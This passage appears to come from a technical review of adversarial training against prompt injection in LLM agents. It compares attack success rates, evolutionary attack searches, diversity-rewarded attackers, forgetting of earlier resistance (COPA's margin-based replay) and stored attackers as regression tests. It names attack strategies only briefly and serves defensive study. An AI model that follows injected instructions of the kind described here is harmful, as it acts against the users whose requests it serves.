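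Damianakis and Psounis rightly cite this rise as evidence that a defence needs varied training, but the other attack results improved. Across all the unseen static attacks, the ASR fell from 33.3 to 19.6 per cent. A fresh evolutionary search succeeded in 16 of 40 cases (40 per cent) after the training, compared with 23 of 40 (57.5 per cent) before it. The test had at most 420 static cases, so part of a five-point rise in one family could be due to chance. The harm to usefulness was clearer, as the model completed 49.5 per cent of its ordinary tasks after the training, down from 61.9 per cent. A developer with a preset limit on lost utility would have rejected this version for that reason alone.

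He and colleagues then tried to make the attacks more varied. A language model describes the strategy behind each successful attack, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished. The software reduces these descriptions to a small set of basic strategies, and the attacker gets a higher reward for an attack that doesn't fit those strategies well. Counting different wordings would not work as well, because an attacker can reword one idea indefinitely.

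Over five successive phases without this reward, the attacks became more alike, and the ASR for an unseen type of attack on the models trained with them rose from 20 to 25 per cent. With the reward, the attacks became more varied and the ASR fell from 50 to 20 per cent. This trend suggests that variety helps, but the run with the reward started with a much higher ASR and ended only five percentage points below the other. Damianakis and Psounis cite firmer evidence from research on jailbreaks, in which training examples that covered more skills protected better against unseen attacks, even when the number of examples was the same.

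A model's security and usefulness also depend on what it learns to check. He and colleagues trained another version to reason, before each action, about whether that action followed from the user's request. The attack success rate for unseen static attacks dropped to 4.2 per cent, and the evolutionary search succeeded in 11 of the 40 cases. This version completed 54.6 per cent of the ordinary tasks, so the reasoning also recovered part of the lost usefulness. This check relies much more on the user's words, which an outsider can't rewrite, than on recognising what an attack looks like.

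### When a new fix undoes an old one

Training a model on new attacks can also weaken its resistance to old ones, because the same weights have to store both lessons. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, measured it by training Llama 3.1 8B on nine types of injection, one after another. Their measure, backward transfer, compares how well the model resists each type at the end with how well it did just after learning it:

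backward transfer = the average, over all types except the last, of (share of attacks resisted at the end − share resisted just after training on that type)

A negative figure means that the model has forgotten some of its earlier protection.

COPA counters this by mixing old attacks into each new stage. It stores 60 examples, each with an attack, a safe answer and an unsafe one. To decide which to repeat, it calculates a margin:

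margin = log(probability of the safe answer) − log(probability of the unsafe answer)

A low margin means the model is close to giving the unsafe answer, or already prefers it. COPA recalculates the margins before each stage and repeats low-margin examples more often. At a standard setting, an example with a margin of 1 is about seven times as likely to come up as one with a margin of 3.

| Training | ASR | Backward transfer |
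|---|---|---|
| COPA | 3.5% | +2.8 points |
| Old examples chosen at random | 16.3% | +0.3 points |
| COPA with a different training method (DPO) | 33.5% | −23.1 points |

COPA usually trains with GRPO, which uses newly written answers. With DPO, which uses stored pairs of answers, the model lost an average of 23 percentage points of its resistance to earlier attacks, even though training also repeated old examples. Keeping the old attacks is therefore not enough if the training method overwrites what the model learned from them. An average can also hide forgetting. COPA's average gain of 2.8 points could also result from a five-point improvement on seven types of attack and a drop of about 13 points on the eighth, so a team should check its regression test results separately for each type.

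COPA also did well on six types of injection that Sood and colleagues had left out of training, and on strings optimised with gradients. Its ASR stayed below 6 per cent in every setting, while the undefended model's reached 74 per cent. But the nine training types came from an existing benchmark in a fixed order, so no attacker adapted to the defence as it changed. Sood and colleagues also don't say whether they optimised the strings against the defended model or an ordinary one.

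The evidence that models stay useful after COPA training is weak. The training gives full marks for any safe answer, including a refusal. Sood and colleagues checked for damage with two multiple-choice exams. On one of them, GPQA, the model scored 31 per cent with COPA and 30 per cent without it. Guessing would score 25 per cent, because each question has four options, so the model's score had little room to fall. Neither exam tests whether the model would still summarise an email that contains a request.

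A team can keep its old attackers as well as its old attacks. *CoER* (2026) trains a defending model against the current attacker and earlier ones, then uses the stored attackers to find remaining weaknesses and trains the model on checked examples of the right response. A stored attacker is a stronger regression test than a stored email because it can write a new email when the filter changes, but it requires running a search each time.

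Fixes in conventional software don't fade in this way. A rule that lets the assistant write only to contacts works the same after the provider retrains the model, and it lasts until someone removes it, perhaps because a user complained. Resistance that the model learned can change with every new version the provider releases, even if the application developer changes nothing. The developer should therefore replay the saved attacks, repeat the benign tests and run a new search after every model change and every fix of their own.
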